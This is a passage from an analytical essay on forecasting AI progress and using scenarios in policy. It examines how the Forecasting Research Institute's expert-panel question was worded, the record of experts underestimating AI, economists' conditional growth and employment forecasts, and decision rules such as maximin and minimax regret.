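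The history of RCP8.5 also doesn't show that Take-Off, the most extreme AI scenario, is exaggerated. Growth in emissions slowed after 2011, while in METR's figures AI was still improving fast in early 2026. Hausfather and Peters based their case against RCP8.5 on coal use and the price of clean energy. Dismissing Take-Off would require similar evidence about AI.

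## Asking experts how likely each scenario is

Schneider wanted experts to supply the probabilities missing from climate scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risks, has tried something similar for AI. In November 2025 it reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them a different question and later corrected the report.

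### From a story to a range of outcomes

Experts can assign probabilities to a set of scenarios only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every outcome. Neither the British set nor the OECD's meets both conditions. People must also be able to agree afterwards which scenario happened.

The probability of a detailed scenario is hard to estimate because the scenario describes only one of a huge number of possible futures. If all 15,625 combinations of scores in the 2026 British set were equally likely, the exact combination in Take-Off would have a chance of about 0.006%. An expert who gives Take-Off 10% must mean something broader, such as every future that looks more like Take-Off than like the other four scenarios. Nobody can check the 10% until someone has said which futures it covers.

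Organisers can define the boundaries between scenarios by something measurable, such as the length of software task that AI completes in METR's tests. But the experts would then be estimating probabilities for software skills alone. The OECD scenarios also differ in how much guidance AI needs and how well it does physical work, and these may improve at different speeds.

The alternative is to ask which scenario will match reality best overall. This covers every future, because some scenario always matches best, and it keeps more of each scenario's story. But which futures count toward a scenario then depends on the other scenarios in the set. Suppose a slow scenario has AI doing one-day jobs in 2030 and a moderate one has it doing five-day jobs. If AI turns out to do three-day jobs, it is three times past the slow scenario but within a factor of two of the moderate one, so the moderate one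 matches best. If the slow scenario had AI doing two-day jobs instead, the same result would count as slow. Scenario writers can therefore make the slow scenario more likely to match best by giving it more capable AI.

Someone also has to judge which match is best. The institute planned to settle this with a vote, and that led to its mistake.

### The expert panel's three scenarios

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. They answer forecasting questions every month, as do groups of superforecasters and members of the public. One of the first questions described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

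| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
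| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough to win a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any American home as well as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work reliably and for no more than a professional's salary. The scenarios did not depend on adoption, so a country could be in the rapid scenario even if it banned AI from every office. The minister would need a separate forecast of how each scenario would affect her graduates' jobs.

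On average, the experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Members of the public gave the rapid scenario 26%. Murphy and colleagues reported averages here because medians need not add up to 100%. If three experts were each certain of a different scenario, the median for every scenario would be zero. They presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario, and contrasted it with the forecasts of AI company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

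But in 2025 the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in a later survey, not how likely each scenario was. It will run that survey in December 2030, asking the same panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches progress by then.

### Why the answers differ

titotal, the blogger who took apart the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, explained why this matters, and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the problem first. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

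0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

So an expert who believes rapid progress is 23% likely should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. Even if she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not progress was rapid, she should say 28%. Both answers are above 23% because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely, which makes a false "rapid" verdict more likely than a missed case of rapid progress.

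The institute's question was one step further away, because it asked for a share of panelists rather than the chance of a verdict. The same calculation works if the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't. But the resulting 36% is an average, and she doesn't expect that share in either case. titotal points out that her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. The institute penalises the square of her error, so she should give the average. If it penalised the size of the error instead, she should say 20%, because she thinks there is a 77% chance that 20% will be exactly right. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

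Readers of the report have the opposite problem, since they see an answer of 23% and want to know what the expert believes. If she expects shares of 90% and 20%, an answer of 23% means she thinks rapid progress is only about 4% likely. If she expects the panel to be cautious, with shares of 60% and 5%, the same answer means she thinks it is about 33% likely. (Like titotal's example, these figures treat everything short of rapid progress as a single case.)

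Some panelists probably didn't answer the question as written. It came with more than three pages of description and no reminder at the end of what the institute was asking. One superforecaster, David Mathers, has said he misread it. Nobody can tell how many panelists instead wrote down how likely they thought rapid progress was, but if most did, then 23% is close to what they believed, and the mistake in the report roughly cancelled the mistake in the answers.

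### The institute's defence

The institute accepted the criticism, and its report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question the experts answered, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

The institute also defended asking the question this way. It wants to measure how accurate its panelists are, and because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, it needs a vote to score them against. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question. The next question in the same survey asked how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact by 2040. The institute told panelists it would never score these answers, because the subject was too subjective, and offered prizes for good explanations instead.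 It could have asked directly about the scenarios on the same terms.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave another reason. Suppose Bob, a stubborn panelist, will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking him what his colleagues will say separates his own view from the panel's, and the institute can reward him for predicting their answers correctly. titotal replies that one question can't separate the two. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely will answer 50%, and so will someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random regardless of what AI can do.

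Karger also said that the error doesn't much affect the report, which has five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest. But only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and anyone looking for the probability of a scenario would quote the one with the error.

### Was the slow scenario too ambitious?

Bouchard's main complaint was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the capabilities the scenario described by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The household robots looked especially optimistic. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, though that question had more detailed requirements.

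The complaint now looks wrong about software. In METR's February 2026 figures, AI has a 12-hour time horizon, which is roughly what the slow scenario describes for nearly five years later, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs.

The complaint about the design of the question is stronger. None of the scenarios described AI stalling at its 2025 level. The instructions said that reasonable people might disagree with the descriptions and asked for the best match overall, so a stall would count as slow progress. The 28% therefore combines a stall with a future in which AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The minister can't use the combined figure, because her coding courses might do well in a stall and badly in the other future.

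The labels may also have influenced the answers. Someone who reads that robots loading dishwashers would be "slow" progress may adjust their idea of normal progress. The institute would have to show some panelists a different slowest scenario to test this.

For the same reason, nobody should apply the panel's estimates to another set of scenarios. The OECD's "Progress Accelerates" sounds like the panel's rapid scenario, but the OECD set has four scenarios, including a stall. Each OECD scenario covers a different range of futures from the panel's scenarios, even where the names are similar.

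### How accurate the forecasters have been

Better wording would show more clearly what experts believe, but their beliefs about AI have often been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

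One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases. The four results are not independent either, since the same advances in language models probably lay behind all of them. Better evidence of a bias is that forecasters have kept making the same mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier underestimates in contests going back to 2021, and the expert panel has since added several more:

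- **Mathematics.** In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.
- **Programming.** In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. A model did so soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. (A reader noted that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so the score was a rough measure.)
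- **Length of tasks.** In spring 2026 the median expert expected the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.

Experts also underestimated AI on the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

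The institute may still have to score the question as a "no" for 2027. Its rules require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize. Some panelists gave low probabilities for this reason. The question is easy to check, but it may not measure what readers care about, because these panelists could score well for understanding the prize rules while someone who correctly expected a solution scores badly.

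Forecasters in the same 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, so it would be a mistake to correct for all this by raising every probability of fast change. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Todd adds that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The record is therefore a reason to raise the probability that AI will be able to do her graduates' work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether employers will stop hiring them.

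Todd chose which forecasts to review, and people who underestimated AI are more interesting to write about now. But he is also a panelist and includes his own failed forecasts, such as the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

Giving more weight to the experts with the best records would hardly have changed the group's estimates of long-term risks in the 2022 tournament, because people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on those risks. There may be a closer link for AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make higher forecasts for benchmarks such as FrontierMath, so the recent results count somewhat in their favour. But as Epoch AI notes, someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks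 are weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

Combining forecasts helps more than choosing a single forecaster to rely on. The tournament's median forecasts were clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. An organiser who publishes experts' probabilities should probably publish a trend line beside them and ask experts whose forecasts depart from it to explain why.

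### The panel's latest timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's newer views on AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

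The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their 50% date was slightly earlier, 2047.

It would be easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Allowing for it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median expert's view.)

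The question is better than the one about the three scenarios because experts give the probability that a majority will agree, rather than a share of votes. Their answers still combine their views of AI and of the panel. A sceptic who expects her colleagues to declare AGI too early would give an earlier date than her own estimate.

Panelists answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved the Millennium problem, so some might give earlier dates now. The record of underestimates also suggests that 2050 is too late, but nobody can work out from benchmark scores how many years to subtract.

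### Better questions

titotal suggests that the institute start by asking panelists directly how likely they think slow, moderate and rapid progress are. It could then ask how likely each is to be the panel's most common answer in 2030, and what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The institute can score the questions about the panel, while the direct question gives readers the number they want. Putting the direct question first should also help, since panelists who have already stated their own view are less likely to repeat it when asked about their colleagues.

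The extra answers would help organisers catch mistakes. Suppose an expert says that rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would give a "rapid" verdict 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it weren't. Those answers imply a 36% chance of a "rapid" verdict. If she puts that chance at 23%, she has probably misread something, and organisers can ask her before they publish.

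They should add a few questions that resolve sooner, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2027. By 2028 they could see whether the people who thought rapid progress was likely had made better or worse forecasts than the rest.

The published result should include the spread of the experts' answers. On the panel's question about rapid progress, the middle half of experts answered between 10% and 30%. If these answers really were probabilities, some would fall below the one-in-six threshold for preparing fully and others above it. The average of 23% doesn't show this.

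For questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues also split the spread into two parts:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance between experts' central estimates

Across the panel's questions, 49% of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The distinction is useful because organisers can investigate a disagreement, for instance by asking both sides which result would change their minds. If every expert is equally unsure, organisers may be able to do little except wait for more evidence.

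Finally, organisers should vary the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 AI researchers and randomly assigned them different phrasings of some questions to measure the effect. This was the survey whose median dates for two similar milestones were 69 years apart. If it had asked about only one, readers would not have known that the other produced such a different answer. The institute could similarly show half its panel an extra scenario in which AI stalls, or give half the panel letters instead of the labels "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". If the rapid scenario got 23% from one half and 12% from the other, the institute should publish both numbers.

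Testing many versions of a question on experts is expensive, but AI could do some of the testing. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI forecasters probably now match skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. Organisers could cheaply test dozens of versions on them and rewrite any that produced wildly different answers. But according to Alexander, AI forecasters underestimate AI progress too, so they are better suited to finding bad questions than to supplying final probabilities.

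## Forecasting what a policy would do in each scenario

Suppose the minister trusts an estimate of a 14% chance of rapid AI progress. She still can't choose between her coding courses and courses on managing AI systems, because she doesn't know how many graduates of each would find work if progress is rapid or if it isn't.

Two of her advisers accept the 14%. They also agree that 60 of every 100 coding graduates will find work if progress isn't rapid, and that courses on managing AI will place 55 of every 100 whatever happens. But the first adviser thinks employers change slowly, so 50 coding graduates would still find work if progress were rapid. The second thinks only 10 would. On average, the coding courses would then place:

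First adviser: 0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 50 = 58.6

Second adviser: 0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 10 = 53.0

If the minister wants as many graduates as possible in work on average, the coding courses are the better choice on the first adviser's figures and the alternative is better on the second's. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 23% would not change either result, because coding stays ahead until that chance passes 50% on the first adviser's figures and 10% on the second's. So she would gain more from finding out which adviser is right about employers than from a better estimate of the speed of AI progress.

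### What economists expect AI to do

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people for both the probabilities and the outcomes. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours, and most of the 4,866 experts invited did not complete it. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region to make up for this had little effect on the results.

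They used the expert panel's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but asked how likely each was to be a future panel's most common choice. This avoids the earlier confusion between probabilities and vote shares. They also told respondents the earlier panel's average answers, including 22.3% for rapid progress, so the new estimates aren't independent of the old ones.

The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

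| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Yearly growth, 2025 to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045 to 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

The growth forecasts for 2030 are consistent with each other. Weighting the three conditional forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47%, close to the overall forecast of 2.5%. Organisers can run this check on any set of conditional forecasts before the outcomes are known.

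The economists expected surprisingly little growth from AI that outperforms every human freelancer. Their forecast for the rapid scenario was lower than the average American growth rate from 1951 to 1973, which was about 4%. Many pointed out that businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity, and others mentioned an ageing population and the time it takes to build power plants. People in AI industry and policy expected higher growth in that scenario, at 5.3% by 2050.

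A flaw in the 2030 forecasts probably makes the effects look smaller. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the survey measures the economy at the start of that year. The 3.3% therefore describes growth before AI has reached the level in the scenario.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. The median economist's 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 after rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. A government could probably cope with 61% with its existing institutions, but at 45.5%, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

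### The effect of retraining

Karger and colleagues then asked what six policies would do if the United States adopted each one alone by the end of 2026. One was a retraining programme for people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation. It would give them up to $25,000 a year for courses, for up to two years, plus career advice and help with moving. A 0.5% payroll tax would pay for it.

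The median economist expected the programme to raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points, or by 1 point (about 2.7 million people) if AI progress was rapid. The expected gain in yearly growth was 0.1 points, or 0.2 with rapid progress. About 72% of the economists supported the programme, more than supported any other policy.

The economists thus expected retraining to do more good in the rapid scenario, whereas the AI Futures Project had rejected retraining as an answer to full automation. The difference may be because the survey was about a date before even the rapid scenario has fully arrived. Some of the economists also doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

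The minister should be careful with these figures even if she ignores the difference between countries. Participation includes people who are looking for work, so a graduate who applies for jobs and gets none still counts as a success. The minister needs a forecast of how many graduates will be employed.

Another of the six policies shows what an exercise can miss by testing a policy inside fixed scenarios. Under a "Manhattan Project for AI", the government would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI development. The median economist expected it to add 0.3 points to growth overall, but only 0.2 points if progress was rapid anyway. One economist noted that part of the benefit would come from making the rapid scenario more likely. In general,

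Expected result with policy = Σ (chance of scenario with policy × expected result in that scenario with policy)

A policy can change a scenario's probability or the outcome within it. If the project raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 20% and lowered the chance of slow progress by the same amount, it would add 0.06 × (3.3 − 2.0), or about 0.08 points, to growth. That effect is small, but changing the probabilities is nearly the whole purpose of a treaty meant to prevent a loss of control over AI. Such a treaty could look useless in each scenario considered separately and still be well worth signing. Karger and colleagues asked how the Manhattan Project would change the scenarios' probabilities, and other exercises could include the same question.

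### Where the disagreement lies

The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean).

They first fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario. They had not asked for low and high forecasts in the other two scenarios, so they worked out a single curve for slow and moderate progress combined. For growth to 2030, they had to drop 7% of the economists because their answers implied an impossible curve. Pooling the rest gave four parts:

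| Share of variance in growth forecasts to 2030 | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The bottom row adds up to about 5%, which is how much the variance of the pooled forecast would fall, on average, if someone told the economists whether progress would be rapid. Most of this reflects each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, so it isn't 5% of the disagreement between them. The right-hand column shows the disagreement, and only about 2% of it (0.3 out of 16.4) lies between scenarios.

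The result could have come out the other way. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. In this example, 89% of the variance lies between the scenarios, and the forecasters disagree mostly about how likely rapid progress is.

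The main reason the real figure is so low is that the economists expected rapid progress to make little difference. In this method, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress contributes

(gap in growth between scenarios)² × (variance of economists' probabilities)

The published figures imply a gap of roughly one percentage point. If the gap were ten points, as some people in the AI industry might expect, the same spread of probabilities would contribute a hundred times as much variance. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about these economists.

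Karger and colleagues overstate their case when they say the disagreement is mainly about the effects of highly capable AI. Of the 16.1% in the table, 10.5 percentage points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and only 5.6 from the rapid one. Two economists who disagree about growth in a slow scenario may be disagreeing about tariffs or immigration, not AI.

Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about speed. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%, a much wider spread than for rapid progress. But their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so separating the two would probably shift only one or two percentage points of the variance, and the finding for 2030 would still hold.

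The finding for 2050 is weaker because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the twenty years after that. One economist wrote that AI would reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario. Another who expected a plateau would give a very different forecast for the same scenario. Under this method, the difference would count as a disagreement about economics, even though it is about AI.

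Even with these limits, the survey is a reason to vary more than the speed of AI progress. The OECD's four scenarios differ in what AI can do but don't specify how employers would use it, so an official could study all four without considering the question that divides the minister's advisers. The 2026 British set does better, because in two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI has the same abilities but employers use it differently. Organisers with room for only four scenarios might do well to combine two levels of AI capability with a fast and a slow economic response.

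### If AI matched top researchers

In August 2025 METR published a smaller survey about more extreme consequences, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters considered what would happen if AI became as good as top human researchers at improving AI.

The forecasters first estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the computing power used for a model multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

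The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, closing most of the gap. Assuming that AI beat people on an existing set of day-long research tasks made little difference, since many forecasters already expected that to happen by 2027.

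This is a good use of conditional forecasts because it shows which evidence is worth collecting before anyone pays to collect it. A government that wants these two groups to agree should fund tests based on month-long projects.

The experts and superforecasters did not agree on what faster progress would do to society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median expert gave a chance above 18% and the median superforecaster gave one below 0.5%. Assuming that progress was three or even ten times as fast raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, but this did not close the gap, since tripling a 0.4% chance gives only 1.2%.

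The pilot suggests that people can agree about the speed of AI and still disagree about its effects. But some of that disagreement may arise because they interpreted the condition differently. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. There were only eight experts, so the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, and one person can change it a lot. METR calls the results only suggestive and says that its experts don't represent the field.

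### Tying scenarios to questions that can be scored

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 in time to use it. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a partial solution in *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). Planners would write several scenarios and give each one a cluster of precise questions that will have answers within a few years. One question, for a scenario in which China becomes dominant, was whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer would show which scenario is coming, but if the forecasts in a cluster all moved the same way, planners would have a reason to rethink before the events happened.

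A question helps only if its likely answer differs between scenarios. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 25% chance that employers will stop hiring junior programmers by 2030. She asks forecasters whether vacancies for junior programmers will fall by a fifth by the end of 2027. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if employers are heading that way and a 20% chance if they aren't. If vacancies do fall by that much, her 25% should rise to

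(0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 50%

If they don't, it should drop to about 14%. The forecasters' answer to the vacancies question can be scored in 2028, but her 60% and 20% can't. The calculation depends on those two numbers, so she should get them from several people and publish them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the proposal that October. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described three scenarios for 2025, based on whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the American AI industry boomed. They broke each scenario into trends, such as rising tensions, and chose statistics to measure each trend. A crowd of forecasters, mostly graduate students, then predicted those statistics.

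Page and colleagues compared each prediction with a projection of past data. The crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Page and colleagues divided this difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. The trend departures for the other measures of tension were 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The average was 0.6, so tensions seemed to be rising faster than past data suggested.

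Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But the largest departure by far was 5.2, for remote software jobs, and it pointed to the third scenario, in which tensions ease and the industry relies on workers around the world. A simple average of the published trends for each scenario would put the third scenario first. They chose not to calculate one because they had too few measures and it would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. That was sensible, since the pandemic had just moved much of the industry to remote work, but it also means that their conclusion rested on their own judgment of which trends mattered as well as on the crowd's forecasts.

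CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* examined the first 16 of these questions to be resolved and found early signs that crowds might be able to spot departures from a trend. This is evidence about the forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the statistics were good indicators of the scenarios. According to CSET, the project became part of a larger forecasting programme in January 2022 to support American policy decisions.

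### Conditional forecasts and causes

Near-term questions help show which scenario is coming, but not what a policy would do in it. An ordinary conditional forecast doesn't show this either, because it describes the futures in which a government adopts the policy, and those futures may differ from the rest for reasons other than the policy.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of mass layoffs. Unemployment would be 9% with the layoffs and 5% without them, and retraining would lower it by half a point in either case. The government has an 80% chance of adopting retraining if the layoffs happen and a 10% chance if they don't. An accurate forecaster would predict unemployment of 7.6% if the government adopts retraining and 5.3% if it doesn't, because the government is more likely to adopt it when there are layoffs. A minister who thought retraining caused the difference would cancel a policy that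 lowers unemployment.

Karger and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy. That is the right instruction, though nobody can check how well people followed it. The scenarios have the same problem. The gap in participation between slow and rapid progress in 2050 is 4.2 points, which they translate into about 10 million lost jobs. They acknowledge that a world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, so the gap isn't purely the effect of AI.

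Most of these forecasts will also never be tested. Only one of the three scenarios can win the vote in 2030, and there will be no outcomes to compare with the forecasts for the other two. The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14% and the chance that the United States would adopt the retraining programme by the end of 2026 at a median of 10%. If the two are independent, there is about a 1.4% chance that both will happen, which is the case in which retraining was forecast to add a full point to participation. Even then, researchers would see participation only with the programme and would have to estimate what it would have been without it.

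Forecasters who know this have less reason to be careful, and those who favour a policy have little to lose by exaggerating its benefits. Experts in the survey earned an hourly rate and could win prizes for well-explained answers, so they were rewarded for effort but not for accuracy.

Studies of past policies offer better evidence of cause and effect. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive that compared people on either side of an eligibility cut-off for an American programme for workers displaced by trade. The programme shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers could move to jobs that AI was not also learning to do, so someone still has to judge how far the result would apply in a rapid scenario.

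The minister could produce some evidence of her own. If twenty colleges want to keep their coding courses and she can pay for ten, she could choose the ten by lottery and ask forecasters beforehand how much the courses will raise employment among applicants. A year later she would have an estimate of the courses' effect on employment at the current level of AI, and a score for each forecaster. She would still need their judgment about rapid progress, but she could give less weight to anyone who had been badly wrong about the existing courses.

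## Choosing a policy across several scenarios

Forecasts of what each policy would do in each scenario can go into a table, with a row for every policy and a column for every scenario. Someone then has to pick a row. Suppose the minister's government is deciding how far to prepare for AI taking over office work. It can wait, build up a programme in stages, or launch a full programme at once. Its advisers estimate the net benefit of each option, in billions of pounds, if AI progress slows, continues or takes off (the numbers are invented):

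| | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Staged | 7 | 7 | −2 |
| Full | −1 | 6 | 8 |

Each option is best in only one future, so the table doesn't settle the choice. The government needs a decision rule, and the usual rules lead to different choices.

### Six decision rules

Write v(a, s) for the result of option a in scenario s, and n for the number of scenarios. Five common rules don't ask anyone to estimate how likely each scenario is:

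| Rule | Score for option a | Wait | Staged | Full | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximax | maxₛ v(a, s) | 10 | 7 | 8 | Wait |
| Maximin | minₛ v(a, s) | −20 | −2 | −1 | Full |
| Minimax regret | maxₛ [best result in s − v(a, s)] | 28 | 10 | 11 | Staged |
| Hurwicz, with α = 0.5 | α maxₛ v(a, s) + (1 − α) minₛ v(a, s) | −5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Full |
| Equal weights | Σₛ v(a, s) ÷ n | −2 | 4 | 4.3 | Full |

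The highest score wins, except under minimax regret, where the lowest does.

Maximax compares only the best results. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it to people with large potential gains, such as those who work with intellectual property. But it ignores losses, so it would still choose Wait if the −20 were −2,000.

Maximin, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares policies only by their worst results. It can therefore give up large gains in other scenarios to avoid a slightly worse outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. In the table it ranks Full above Staged because Full's worst result is −1 and Staged's is −2. If the full programme cost £2 billion more than expected, its worst result would be −3 and the rule would select Staged.

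Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If the government waits and AI takes off, for example, its regret is 8 − (−20) = 28. TU Delft's slides suggest the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. But adding an option that nobody wants can change which of the other options the rule chooses. Suppose an official adds an emergency programme that scores −15, 0 and 12. The best score in a take-off rises from 8 to 12, so Staged's largest regret rises from 10 to 14. Full's largest regret is still 11, because it comes from the slow future, so the rule now chooses Full. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports that Savage himself saw several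 problems with the rule when groups use it. For instance, a view held by one person can count as much as a view held by many.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, described in the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The government scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, where the weight on the best result is α, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the government's optimism. Nobody has a good way to pick α, but the main objection is that the rule ignores everything between the extremes. In the table, it chooses Full if α is below about 0.9 and Wait if α is higher. It can never choose Staged, although Staged beats Full in two of the three futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) make a similar objection in *Tough enough?* to a version of the rule for people who have a range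 of probability estimates.

The equal-weights rule treats every scenario as equally likely, so the number of scenarios affects the result, as it did with the OECD and British sets. If the advisers split the slow future into "stall" and "slow progress", with the same results in each, the averages become 1 for Wait, 4.75 for Staged and 3 for Full. Staged now has the highest average, although the split added no information about AI.

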